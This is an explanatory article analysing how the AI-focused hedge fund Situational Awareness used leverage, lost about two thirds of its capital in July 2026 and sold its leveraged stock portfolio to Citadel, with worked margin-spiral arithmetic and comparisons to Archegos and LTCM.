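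A fund that borrows on too optimistic a forecast can lose most of its capital. If the true excess return is 72%, the best leverage is 2x. At 4x, the gain from the excess return and the loss from volatility are both 288%, so the fund grows no faster than cash in the bank. If the true excess return is 40%, which would still be extraordinary for a share, the loss at 4x exceeds the gain by 128 percentage points. Ignoring interest, a fund that kept its leverage at 4x would typically have about 28% of its capital left after a year.

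This is also why other hedge funds can borrow far more than Situational Awareness did. The ten largest in the United States held assets worth 23.9 times their equity at a recent year-end, according to the Risk.net article *Large hedge funds push leverage to post-pandemic high*. For a portfolio of bonds and offsetting positions with a volatility of 2%, that leverage is optimal if the expected excess return is only about 1% a year.

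Concentration raises volatility because one company's bad news affects more of the portfolio. *Fondstjärnans ras blev en läxa i riskspridning* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, treats the fund as a lesson in diversification and says that 56% of its portfolio was in two stocks. Those stocks, Sandisk and Micron, made up 56% of the holdings in the June 13F filing, not of the whole fund. If the fund had about $30 billion of capital, the two holdings came to about 38% of it, which is still a large share.

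The Kelly formula divides by the square of volatility, so if volatility doubles, the recommended position falls to a quarter of its size. The Free Press is therefore wrong to explain "going full Kelly" as aiming for the highest possible return "without the slightest regard for the potential risk of loss." An investor who ignored risk would maximize the expected return, r + f(μ − r), which keeps rising as f rises, and would borrow as much as the banks allowed.

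Asness's advice is still sound, because an investor who stakes the full Kelly amount can suffer large losses along the way. Under the formula's assumptions, and ignoring interest, the chance of at some point falling to a given fraction of the starting capital equals that fraction, so a full-Kelly investor has a one-in-two chance of at some point being down to half. Staking half as much keeps three quarters of the extra growth and cuts that chance to one in eight. The formula also assumes that the investor can adjust the position at any moment without moving the price, and that lenders never interfere. A large fund in crowded shares can't rely on those assumptions, so it should stay further below the limit.

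Aschenbrenner has not published the returns he expected, so we cannot be sure whether he was at full Kelly. If the fund really was at 4x, it was probably beyond full Kelly, unless he expected something like the first half of 2026 to continue, which he may have. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) reports an argument by Aswath Damodaran of New York University that conviction, which the investment industry treats as a virtue, leads managers into the concentration and borrowing that turn bad months into ruin. Kelly's formula also connects conviction to borrowing. The leverage it recommends is proportional to the expected excess return, so a manager who expects twice the excess return that the evidence supports will borrow until the position is twice as large as it should be.

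### How much did the fund borrow?

The Wall Street Journal figure that Roytburg cites could mean that the fund's positions were three to four times its capital, or four to five times. Baijal's "as high as 400%" matches the top of the first range or the bottom of the second. NDTV's figure of four to five times is what some banks offered to lend, and the fund may have borrowed less.

The reported peak of $45 billion was almost certainly not all capital. If it had been, leverage of 4x would have meant $180 billion of positions. The June filing listed $20.2 billion, so nearly $160 billion would have had to be in positions that a 13F does not cover. Valyu (2026), a research briefing, puts Citadel's purchase at roughly $16 billion. And if $180 billion of positions had moved 30% against the fund, it would have lost $54 billion, more than all of its capital, but the fund survived.

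The $45 billion could instead be the total of the fund's positions. Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* calls the June figure "assets under management", a term the industry uses both for investors' capital and for everything a manager holds, including what it bought with loans.

The table compares four readings. The last two use an estimate of about $30 billion in capital before the loss, since losing 67% of that would leave $10 billion.

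| Reading | Capital at the start of July | Positions | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion is capital, leverage 4x | $45 billion | $180 billion | A 30% move would have wiped out the fund |
| $45 billion is positions, leverage 4x | $11 billion | $45 billion | A 67% loss would leave less than $4 billion |
| $45 billion is positions, capital from the estimate | $30 billion | $45 billion | Leverage of 1.5x is below every report |
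| Capital from the estimate, leverage 2x | $30 billion | $60 billion | Fits the loss, and reaches 4x only after a fall of a third |

The last reading could still fit "three to four times", because leverage rises as prices fall. A fund with $30 billion of capital and $60 billion of positions owes $30 billion. If the positions lose a quarter of their value, it has $15 billion of capital and $45 billion of positions, which is 3x. If they lose a third, it has $10 billion of capital and $40 billion of positions, which is 4x, and it has lost 67% of its capital without borrowing more. The Journal's sources could therefore have been right about a fund that began the month at 2x, if they were describing its last days before the sale.

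The June filing gives some support to a figure near 2x. If the $20.2 billion of listed holdings fell by 27% to 54%, as the main ones did, the fund lost between $5 billion and $11 billion on them. Its total loss was about $20 billion, so it must have lost roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on other positions. If those positions fell by 30%, they were worth $30 billion to $50 billion before the fall. Adding the listed holdings would bring the fund's positions to $50 billion to $70 billion, or about 1.7 to 2.3 times its capital.

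This estimate is rough because it leaves out the discount Citadel received and assumes the fund held its positions all month. The fund was selling as prices fell, so it could have started July with larger positions. The ratio also depends on whether the capital includes the fund's stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, which it kept. Measured against the other $25 billion, the same positions come to between 2 and 2.8 times the capital, close to the lower end of the Journal's range.

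The missing positions could have included short sales, which count toward leverage but do not appear in a 13F. They could also have included shares listed in Seoul, such as SK Hynix. SpotGamma reports that the Kospi, the main Korean share index, lost about a third of its value in July. The fund may also have bought shares in early July, after the date of the filing.

The fund may also have used swaps, but there is no direct evidence that it did. SpotGamma inferred that much of the fund's exposure was in swaps, foreign shares and options, because the fund's reported size was much larger than its disclosed holdings. SpotGamma wrote this in the week of the sale, when the March filing was the latest available. The June filing came out about two weeks later and listed $20.2 billion in holdings, close to SpotGamma's estimate of $20 billion to $24 billion for the whole fund. After accounting for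 borrowing, there is still a gap between the fund's total exposure and its disclosed holdings, but short positions and Korean shares could explain it without swaps.

The lenders' records could settle both questions. bitfinance writes that the fund split its positions among four prime brokers, so that each saw only its own part. The SEC has since subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, according to a New York Times report cited in *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026).

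## How the July fall became a forced sale

None of the fund's banks has said when it made its first margin call. The pressure seems to have begun early, because Sandisk, one of the fund's largest listed holdings, had lost more than a quarter of its value by mid-July. The worst days came at the end of the month, and by Wednesday 29 July the fund was looking for buyers.

### AI shares from 7 to 24 July

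The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 chip makers and suppliers, doubled in the first half of 2026, according to *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (van Doorn, 2026). On 7 July, Samsung's quarterly results set off a fall in AI shares around the world. *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (Morningstar, 2026) reports that SK Hynix lost 6%, three days before its US listing. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, told clients that such selling is typical late in a long rise, "when expectations begin to outrun fundamentals".

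The fund seems to have added to its memory bet that same week. Valyu's *Situationally Unaware* (2026) puts its order in the SK Hynix listing at about $7 billion, roughly a quarter of the shares on offer. If the order was filled in full, every 10% fall in the price cost the fund $700 million. The figure needs confirmation, since Valyu also reports that the US-listed shares fell 47% from a peak in June, when they didn't start trading until Friday 10 July. They did well that day, but early the next week, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap*, they fell 9% in a day and Sandisk fell almost 13%. A mild US inflation report on 14 July brought a brief rebound, but by Friday 17 July the chip index was down 18.2% for the month.

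Most explanations of the fall start with spending on AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 7% on 23 July after raising its 2026 capital spending forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, although its cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, as the broker Vested Finance (2026) noted. Investors doubted that technology companies could keep spending at this rate without larger profits, and the share prices of companies supplying memory and electricity made sense only if the spending continued for years. The higher forecast could therefore hurt the fund even though it meant Alphabet would buy more from such suppliers.

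Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, also blame higher borrowing costs. Higher interest rates make data centers more expensive to finance and reduce what investors will pay for profits expected many years from now. Competition from China was another worry. Market Matters' *Philadelphia Semiconductor SOX Index* adds that reports emerged late in the month that Anthropic was developing its own AI chip.

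### The letter of 24 July

Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors on 24 July, about a month after chip shares had peaked. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness seeks fresh capital after tech sell-off* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, he acknowledged that the fall had hurt the portfolio, particularly in Asian technology shares. But he said AI shares were the most attractive they had been since early 2025, probably referring to the weeks after DeepSeek's release, when the fund had bought while others sold. He expected a stock market listing by Anthropic, possibly later in the year, to help prices recover. In a postscript quoted by Valyu, he mentioned opportunities that seemed like "a particularly good time to add funds", and investors had until 1 August to do so.

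The published accounts of the letter include the 439% gain to the end of June but not the size of the loss since then, the figure that an investor deciding whether to add money would have needed most. The accounts also don't show whether the banks were already asking for collateral. If the banks were, the letter was partly a request for help, and its readers had no way of knowing that. Aschenbrenner may well have believed what he wrote about prices. Money that investors committed for 1 August would have arrived two days after the sale.

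### Seoul and the Federal Reserve, 27 to 29 July

On Tuesday 28 July, SK Hynix fell 14.65% in Seoul and Samsung 13.39%. Foreign investors had sold 6.8 trillion won (about $4.7 billion) of the two companies' shares in two days, according to fnnews' *On U.S. and China Headwinds, Foreign Investors Dumped Samsung Electronics* (2026). The two companies make up more than half of the Kospi index, which dropped 10.8%.

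SK Hynix then reported that its quarterly profit had risen sixfold, but investors had hoped for more. On Wednesday the Kospi fell as much as 12.6% during the day. By then the rout had wiped up to $2.18 trillion off the Korean stock market, as Hunter, Wee and Lee reported in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records*.

Later that Wednesday, the Federal Reserve left its interest rate at 3.50% to 3.75%, though three of the 12 voting members wanted an increase. Most investors had expected no change, according to Reuters' *Wall Street closes down sharply after Fed holds rates unchanged* (2026), but shares fell, possibly because of moves in the bond market. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose to 5.21%, the highest in 19 years, while the two-year yield fell. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street is panicking over Kevin Warsh’s patience*, explains that investors now saw less chance of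 an immediate rate rise and more risk of lasting inflation. They therefore wanted a higher return for lending over decades, which made long-term borrowing more expensive.

The Nasdaq 100 lost 2.1% that day and closed 11% below its June record. Sandisk touched $998.19, down from $2,273.73 at the end of June, according to Briefing.com's *S&P 500 masks underlying volatility* (2026).

Over the whole month, however, the broad US market hardly moved, as Lazzaro and Jain (2026) noted for S&P Global. The table includes their figures. The chip index figures come from Vlastelica (2026), *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, and those for the Korean companies come from Fortune (2026). The figures for Micron, Nebius and CoreWeave come from Faber (2026), *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, and the Sandisk changes come from Briefing.com's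 prices.

| Share or index | Change in July |
|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.3% |
| S&P 500 | −0.1% |
| Russell 2000 (smaller US companies) | −3.1% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −21% |
| Samsung | −21% |
| SK Hynix | −35% |
| Micron, Nebius and CoreWeave | Each down more than 35% by the morning of 30 July |
| Sandisk | −56% at its low on 29 July, −45% on 31 July |

Reports differ on how bad July was for chip shares. Vlastelica calls it the index's worst month since October 2008, while Roytburg's article on the wedding calls it the sector's worst since 2002. Benzinga's *Semiconductor ETF SOXX Eyes Worst Month Since 2001* (2026) gives a loss of 27.43% for a large fund of chip shares. Most of the difference is probably because Benzinga published its figure on 30 July, before the end-of-month recovery was complete.

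The Free Press states that the software shares the fund had shorted rose about as much as the AI shares fell. This is difficult to check because Faber names Adobe as a short position that moved sharply against the fund but gives no percentage.

### The feedback loop

*Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) describes how a fund with large, concentrated holdings can trigger another margin call by selling to meet the first. The sales push down the value of its remaining collateral, so the broker has to ask for more.

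A fund with capital of 1 and debt of 3 holds positions of 4, so its leverage is 4x. If prices fall 10%, the positions drop to 3.6 and the capital to 0.6, which raises leverage to 6x without any new borrowing. If the lenders insist on 4x, a fund with capital of 0.6 can hold only 2.4, so it must sell 1.2, a third of its remaining positions.

Now suppose that selling 1.2 lowers prices by 5%, and that smaller sales have proportionally smaller effects. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the fund sells at the old price and only the shares it keeps lose value.

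| Step | Positions | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4x |
| Prices fall 10% | 3.60 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 6x |
| The fund sells 1.20 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 4x |
| Its sale lowers prices 5% | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.48 | 4.75x |
| The fund sells 0.36 | 1.92 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 4x |
| Its sale lowers prices 1.5% | 1.89 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 4.2x |

Each round is smaller than the last, and the fund ends with about 0.44 in capital. Prices have fallen 16% instead of 10%, and the fund has lost 56% of its capital instead of 40%. If selling 1.2 lowered prices by 10% rather than 5%, prices would fall 26% in total and the fund would have about 0.24 left.

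A short formula shows what makes the loop stronger. Let C be the fund's capital at the start of a round, L the leverage its lenders allow, and k the fall in prices from selling one unit. If prices fall by a fraction p, the fund loses LCp of capital and must sell L(L − 1)Cp to return to L. Its sale then lowers prices by

kCL(L − 1) × p

When kCL(L − 1) is less than 1, each fall is smaller than the one before. In the table, this product starts at 0.5, so the 10% fall leads to a further 5% fall. It then drops to 0.3 because the fund has less capital. When the product is above 1, the falls grow until the fund has shrunk enough to bring the product below 1 or has no capital left.

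L(L − 1) is 2 at 2x leverage and 12 at 4x, so the loop is six times as strong at 4x. This is one reason it matters whether Situational Awareness started July nearer 2x or 4x. The fund's size also mattered, as it had multiplied C many times over in less than two years while buying more of the same few companies.

The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen analyzed this kind of loop in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). Market liquidity is how easily traders can sell an asset without moving its price, and funding liquidity is how easily they can borrow. Each depends on the other, because traders need loans to buy what others are selling, and lenders offer better terms on assets they could sell quickly. When losses force traders to sell, their sales lower prices and cause more losses, as in the table. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral.

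They also describe a margin spiral, in which lenders respond to large price swings by requiring more capital behind each loan. If the lenders in the example allowed only 3x leverage after the first fall, the fund could hold just 1.8 and would have to sell half of its positions rather than a third. Whether the banks tightened their terms for Situational Awareness in July is not public.

Aschenbrenner's letter of 30 July fits the theory. He wrote that keeping the portfolio within its risk limits became harder "as positions rapidly moved against us and market liquidity dried up", Sen and Saini reported. According to Roytburg, Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet the banks' demands, and the sales lowered prices further. Neither he nor the banks have published how much he sold before the final deal.

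The fund was not the only forced seller. Many small investors in Korea had borrowed too, and some had bought leveraged exchange-traded funds, which are designed to return a multiple of a share's daily gain or loss. To maintain that multiple, these funds have to sell at the end of every falling day, as the fund in the table does. One investor told Bloomberg, in the article that Fortune carried, that he had borrowed 50 million won against his apartment to trade shares. Market Matters blames the unwinding of such leverage for SK Hynix's fall on 28 July, which it calls the worst in 18 years.

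It is uncertain how much of the July fall came from Situational Awareness itself. 76research, an investment newsletter, writes that nobody can know precisely, but that "a lot of the pressure" was clearly linked to the fund. That is hard to believe for Korea, where the market had lost up to $2.18 trillion, because the fund's positions came to an estimated $50 billion to $70 billion. The fund's sales could have mattered much more for smaller companies such as Core Scientific, where it owned over 5% of the shares.

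### The search for cash

Selling shares to raise money lowered the value of the fund's remaining holdings. Raising new money from investors, or selling assets its lenders did not hold as collateral, would have avoided that. The Financial Times reported that the fund had approached existing investors and lenders for capital and offered some investors assets from its portfolio. One person told the paper that these conversations were ad hoc, not an organized fundraising round.

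Aschenbrenner approached two venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia, about buying private holdings, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares. If the lenders wanted the fund back at 4x leverage, raising $3.5 billion in cash would have reduced its leverage as much as selling $14 billion of stocks. That would have nearly replaced the sale to Citadel, which involved about $16 billion.

Accounts differ on why the Anthropic sale did not happen. Roytburg writes that the deal "fell apart". 张, relaying the Wall Street Journal, writes that the fund agreed late on Wednesday to sell to a group led by Greenoaks and Sequoia, then withdrew on Thursday morning. The Currency's excerpt from the Journal's report also mentions a deal late in the process. The most likely explanation is that Aschenbrenner no longer needed to sell the stake once Citadel had agreed to buy the shares.

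### Did rivals trade against the fund?

In his letter of 30 July, Aschenbrenner complained of adverse trading in shares associated with the fund and compared its situation to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". 张 reports that he blamed short sellers for part of the losses. According to Roytburg's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported that rival traders had worked out what he owned and shorted it because they expected him to have to sell. So many people followed his filings that his holdings would not have been difficult to work out.

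*Predatory Trading* (2005), also by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, models what happens when traders know that someone else must sell. They sell first and buy back later at a lower price. The price falls further than it otherwise would, and the trader in trouble gets less for the assets. The others don't have to coordinate or sell short, because a shareholder can simply sell shares they already own and buy them back later.

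The best data against Aschenbrenner's account come from S3 Partners, which tracks short selling. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack* reports that the firm's founder, Bob Sloan, told Bloomberg he saw no sign of widespread predatory trading. Short sales had risen this year by 122% in the solar company T1 Energy and by 98% in IREN, but had fallen by 10% in Sandisk and 7% in Applied Digital.

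Sloan also estimated that 30% to 40% of the short sales in CoreWeave and Core Scientific were hedges by owners of convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares. These investors short the shares to protect their bonds, whatever they think of the company. Short positions in CoreWeave had dropped by about two thirds since June, but a large attack by short sellers in late July should have increased them.

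These figures make a broad attack by short sellers unlikely, but they are little help in judging whether shareholders sold ahead of the fund. Short-sale data exclude those sales, and a burst of trading in the last week of July could be too brief to show up in changes over a whole year. The sharp rebound in several of the fund's smaller holdings on 30 July is also inconclusive, because prices would recover after any forced sale, whether or not other traders had exploited it.

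In *A Story as Old as Time*, finance professor Craig Pirrong (2026) calls it "kind of pathetic" to blame short sellers and puts the responsibility on the fund's leverage and the banks that supplied it. He also writes that other traders noticed the fund's distress, sold the shares it owned and made its losses much worse, which is close to Aschenbrenner's own complaint. Both explanations can be right, since a fund without debt could have held its shares through the same selling. Some traders probably did trade against the fund, but they could do so only because it was already in trouble.

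### The Citadel Securities note

Some of Aschenbrenner's supporters have made the more serious accusation that Ken Griffin brought the fund down on purpose and then bought its shares cheaply. Their evidence is Flight (2026), *Fed Views*, a research note of 27 July in which Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, predicted that the Fed would raise interest rates that Wednesday. He argued that a surprise would do more to convince companies and workers that the Fed would not tolerate inflation, though he called the decision "a close call". Aschenbrenner does not make this accusation in the reported parts of his letters.

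The note is weak evidence for the idea, although a trader in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model can profit from causing another's crisis. The market maker published the note, not the hedge fund that bought the portfolio. Flight and his colleagues had also held the note's view on rates for weeks. In a June note, before the fund's July losses began, Citadel Securities (2026) already saw a risk of higher rates, and Flight writes that the firm had then forecast increases in September and December.

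The market reacted little to the new note. On the day it appeared, a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 0.02% and one tracking the Nasdaq 100 lost 0.31%, according to Benzinga's *Is Citadel's Surprise July Rate Hike Call Viable?* (2026). Market prices at the end of that day implied a 38% chance of a rate increase. The chance had been higher two weeks before the note, at 41.7% on 13 July, but fell to 16.6% a day later, Interactive Brokers reported. It was down to 30% on the eve of the Fed's decision, according to Morningstar's *Fed Holds Steady in July, Giving Few Hints On What’s to Come*.

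The Fed then did not raise rates, a decision the bond manager PIMCO described as milder than market prices had implied. If the note had frightened investors into selling shares, the decision should have reassured them, but shares fell. The note may have added to the disappointment in the bond market by leading some investors to expect a tougher Fed, but with the odds at 30%, that effect was probably minor.

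Pirrong responds to the accusation against Citadel by arguing that the fund "was already teetering" and that the Fed, not Citadel's mistaken forecast, caused the last sell-off. The first point is sound, but the second gives the Fed too much weight, because the Korean market had crashed on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, hours before the Fed's decision.

Citadel's results also make a plot less likely. Its flagship fund, Wellington, had gained only about 0.45% in July before the purchase, according to 杨 in *抄底Situational Awareness后，Citadel旗舰基金单月急涨6%*. A large bet on Situational Awareness's collapse would probably have earned more, although losses elsewhere in a fund as diversified as Wellington could have hidden the gain. Nobody has produced a document or witness connecting Flight's forecast with Situational Awareness's positions. The accusation rests on the timing and the profit Citadel made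 afterward.

### The loss for July

On Thursday 30 July, with a day of trading left in the month, Aschenbrenner estimated the fund's July loss at about 67%. The final figure was probably close to that, because the fund had already sold most of its listed shares and repaid its loans. It also depends on how the fund valued its private stakes, which have no market price. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," he told investors in the letter that Sen and Saini saw.

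Other funds with similar holdings also lost money that month, but far less. 杨 reports that Whale Rock Capital Management's main hedge fund fell 21.7%, about as much as the chip index, and Turion, a fund at Point72 that trades AI hardware and chip companies, fell 11.4%.

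## The overnight sale and Citadel's profit

In the last week of July, traders were passing around rumors that at least one large fund was in trouble, and Griffin gathered his senior staff to investigate. By the morning of Wednesday 29 July, Citadel executives had contacted Situational Awareness and Griffin had spoken to Aschenbrenner, according to people who described the events to Reuters (Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen).

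Other accounts date the first contact differently. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal reconstruction that puts it on Tuesday 28 July, while 杨 puts it late on Wednesday night. Both could be right if the first call was on Tuesday and serious bargaining began on Wednesday night. Both firms declined to comment to Reuters.

### Two negotiations in one night

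On Wednesday the fund was trying to sell private shares to one group of buyers and listed shares to another. The Anthropic shares were hard to sell quickly because Anthropic has to approve transfers of its stock, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned shares. Besides Greenoaks and Sequoia, it tried XN, a New York investment firm, and the office that manages Michael Dell's money. It offered a 20% discount and set a 12-hour deadline. Someone acting for the fund also called David Mann, whose family office owns Anthropic shares. Mann told the Journal he had concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell".

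Dina writes that the Greenoaks group worked through the night without knowing about the talks with Citadel. The fund kept its Anthropic stake, although the title of Dina's article suggests otherwise. A Bloomberg report, relayed in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal*, supports the view that Citadel's cash made selling the stake unnecessary.

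Two of the firms that the fund approached, Greenoaks and XN, had links to its investors. 杨 names Greenoaks' founder, Neil Mehta, and the foundation of XN's founder, Gaurav Kapadia, as investors in the fund. A low price would have helped the two firms as buyers but reduced the value of these existing investments.

Jane Street, a trading firm that reportedly bid for the listed shares, had the same conflict, as it was also an investor in Situational Awareness. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) reported in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the firm lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. Part of that loss came from the fund and part from bets on Asian shares. Millennium was the other rival bidder. Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie (2026), also of Reuters, mention only Millennium, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times both reported that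 Citadel had beaten Jane Street and Millennium.

Griffin stayed up all night with four executives, including Citadel's co-chief investment officer, Pablo Salame, and its chief legal officer, Shawn Fagan. They went through the fund's positions and judged how easily Citadel could sell each one. The talks had first covered everything the fund could sell quickly, then narrowed to the positions it had financed with loans. Citadel won the deal early on Thursday 30 July, and the two firms signed that day.

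Few firms could have bid. Ghose (2026) points out in *Citadel pounces* that a buyer had no time to study the companies or arrange financing, so it had to already have the knowledge, risk systems and money. Ghose thinks Citadel had an advantage over Millennium because it has a large central team that adds to or hedges its other teams' positions, and because its risk limits are less strict. Even so, $16 billion of shares was a big purchase for Citadel, equal to almost a quarter of the $71 billion it manages.

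### What Citadel bought and what it paid

Most reports put the fund's public portfolio at $16 billion and the discount at about 10%. According to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026), Citadel bought the "lion's share" of the portfolio at that discount. Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie put the discount at "more than 10%". Each extra percentage point on $16 billion would be worth $160 million.

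Early reports disagreed about how much of the portfolio the fund had sold. Axios ran the headline *AI-focused hedge fund sells all of its stocks* (2026), and Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) says the fund sold "its public book". But Zuckerman and colleagues reported in the Journal on the same day that Citadel had bought only the part of the portfolio financed with borrowed money, and that the fund had kept the rest.

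The Journal's version is more likely to be right because it is more specific and matches the later reconstruction, in which the two sides began by negotiating over the whole portfolio and settled on the leveraged part. Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues also wrote that Citadel had bought "a chunk" of the portfolio. The fund also had less reason to accept a discount on shares that had no loans against them.

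The value of the discount depends on whether the $16 billion refers to the whole portfolio, the shares Citadel bought, or the price it paid. If Citadel bought $16 billion of shares at 10% off, it paid $14.4 billion and the discount was worth $1.6 billion. If it bought only three quarters of a $16 billion portfolio, the discount was worth $1.2 billion. If it paid $16 billion after the discount, the shares were worth about $17.8 billion and the discount was worth about $1.8 billion.

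### Why the lenders agreed

Sosnick describes the purchase as a deal with both the fund and its prime brokers. The brokers had to take part because they held the shares as collateral, and the fund could not deliver them to Citadel until the brokers released them.

The lenders and the fund's investors had different interests in the price. Suppose the $16 billion of shares had $12 billion of loans against them, which is leverage of 4x. Citadel pays $14.4 billion, the banks take back their $12 billion, and the fund keeps $2.4 billion, compared with $4 billion if there were no discount. The banks would be repaid in full at any discount up to 25%, so they have little reason to hold out for a better offer, while the investors bear the whole cost of the discount.

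Leverage multiplies a discount as it does a fall in prices, so in the example a 10% discount reduces the capital by 40%. The leverage of the part Citadel bought is unknown, but it must have been higher than the whole fund's, because the fund kept the holdings that had no loans against them.

The discount was a small part of the July loss, most of which came from falling prices and the fund's earlier sales. Dina estimates the loss at roughly $30 billion, or 67% of the reported $45 billion peak. The $1.6 billion discount was about 5% of that loss. If the $45 billion included borrowed money and the loss was closer to $20 billion, the discount was about 8% of it.

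### Selling to one buyer

A fund that sells a large holding gradually gets a worse price with each sale. If the price falls steadily, the fund's average discount from the starting price is half the total fall. A single buyer's 10% discount is therefore better if selling gradually would lower the price by more than 20%.

The threshold is lower if the fund is keeping other shares in the same companies, because those lose value too. Let V be the value of the shares it sells, R the value of the similar shares it keeps, and d the single buyer's discount. Assuming the single sale doesn't move the market, the two methods cost the same when

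xV/2 + xR = dV, or x = dV / (V/2 + R)

With V at $16 billion, d at 10% and an invented R of $4 billion, x is about 13%. SK Hynix shares had fallen more than that on 28 July.

Some prices would have fallen more than others. Investors trade so many Micron shares every day that the fund could probably have sold its holding over a week or two at a loss of less than 10%. It could not have sold its Core Scientific shares that way, because it owned more than 5% of the company. But the fund didn't have a week or two, and each day of selling gave other traders another chance to sell ahead of it.

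### Archegos, 2021

Semafor calls the sale "an AI-age sequel to the Archegos fiasco". Archegos managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune. By March 2021 it had used swaps with several banks to make enormous bets on a few companies. When those shares fell, it could not meet its margin calls. The banks discussed winding down the positions together but did not agree on a plan. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold quickly. Credit Suisse and Nomura were slower; Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion and Nomura lost nearly $3 billion.

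Banks in that position have a strong incentive to sell first. Suppose two banks have each lent $8.5 billion against $10 billion of the same shares. If both sell slowly, each recovers its full loan. If only one sells immediately, it also recovers its full loan, but it pushes the price down so far that the other bank loses $1.5 billion. If both sell immediately, each loses $0.5 billion.

Selling at once is never worse for a bank than waiting, whatever the other bank does. A bank gains nothing extra by waiting, because any money above the loan amount belongs to the client. So both banks sell and both lose money, although neither would have lost any if each could have trusted the other to wait.

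Situational Awareness also had several lenders, and a sale that repaid them all at once removed their reason to race each other to sell. The banks remembered Archegos, and Ghose suspects this made them either more cautious or more aggressive with Aschenbrenner, "depending on which side of the table you sit on". Ghose says Goldman had been as lucky as it was smart in 2021.

### Long-Term Capital Management, Amaranth and Sowood

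Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with far more leverage than Situational Awareness, lost most of its capital in 1998. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's lenders together because it feared what would happen if they all sold at once. Fourteen financial firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund, took 90% ownership and sold its positions gradually.

That arrangement also replaced many sellers with one patient owner. But Long-Term Capital Management's lenders took on the remaining risk themselves, while Situational Awareness's lenders received cash and passed the risk to Citadel. Long-Term Capital Management's original owners kept a tenth of their fund, but Aschenbrenner's investors still owned all of theirs, though it had become much smaller.

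Citadel bought assets cheaply after the 1998 collapse, according to MoneyWeek's *Ken Griffin*. Its best-known purchase of this kind was in September 2006, from Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that had lost $6.4 billion, mostly on natural gas. Amaranth could not meet its margin calls and paid JPMorgan and Citadel $2.15 billion to take over its remaining energy trades, Ghose writes. JPMorgan then sold its share to Citadel, which profited more. Amaranth was much weaker than Situational Awareness, since it had to pay others to take its positions, while Aschenbrenner could still sell his for about 90% of their market price.

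Sowood Capital Management, a $3 billion fund with heavy losses in credit markets, sold most of its portfolio to Citadel in 2007. Its founder, Jeffrey Larson, told clients that Citadel had offered "the only immediate and comprehensive solution". Aschenbrenner, by contrast, seems to have had three interested firms, which gave him some protection against a very low bid.

Buying in a crisis is risky. In 2008, a year after the Sowood deal, Citadel lost more than half of its own capital, and MoneyWeek recalls rumors that it would need a government bailout. In 2021, Citadel and the hedge fund Point72 rescued Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet against the retailer GameStop, by putting $2.75 billion into it instead of buying its positions. Melvin closed the next year, but Citadel reportedly avoided a loss, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s crisis investing playbook back in focus after AI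 hedge fund rescue*.

### The rebound

Shares the fund had owned began to rise on Thursday, when news of the sale came out. The Daily Upside reports that over five trading days CoreWeave gained 47%, Sandisk 33% and SK Hynix 19%. These gains still left the shares below their old prices. CoreWeave had at times been 50% below its peak, and a share that halves and then gains 47% is still 26% below where it started.

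Sosnick attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller. Before the deal, anyone buying these shares had to expect the fund to sell more the next day, but Citadel could choose when to sell. Investors who spoke to Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie also thought the purchase had steadied the market on the last two trading days of July.

But Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also confirmed that week that they would keep spending heavily on AI, which was very good news for companies that sell memory and computing power. The rebound fits the view that forced selling had pushed prices too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

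### Citadel's gains in July

Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie obtained the July results of Citadel's three large funds from an investor. Wellington, the flagship, gained about 6% and was up 12% for the year. The tactical trading fund, which combines stock picking with computer-driven strategies, gained 11%, and the equities fund gained 14.2%. Both were up 27% for the year. Other outlets reported that Wellington gained 5.9% in its best month since 2022. The Daily Upside reported that the other two funds had their best month on record.

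The discount counted as profit almost immediately, because a fund values its shares at market prices. Citadel paid $90 for shares trading at $100, so it showed a $10 gain even if the price did not move.

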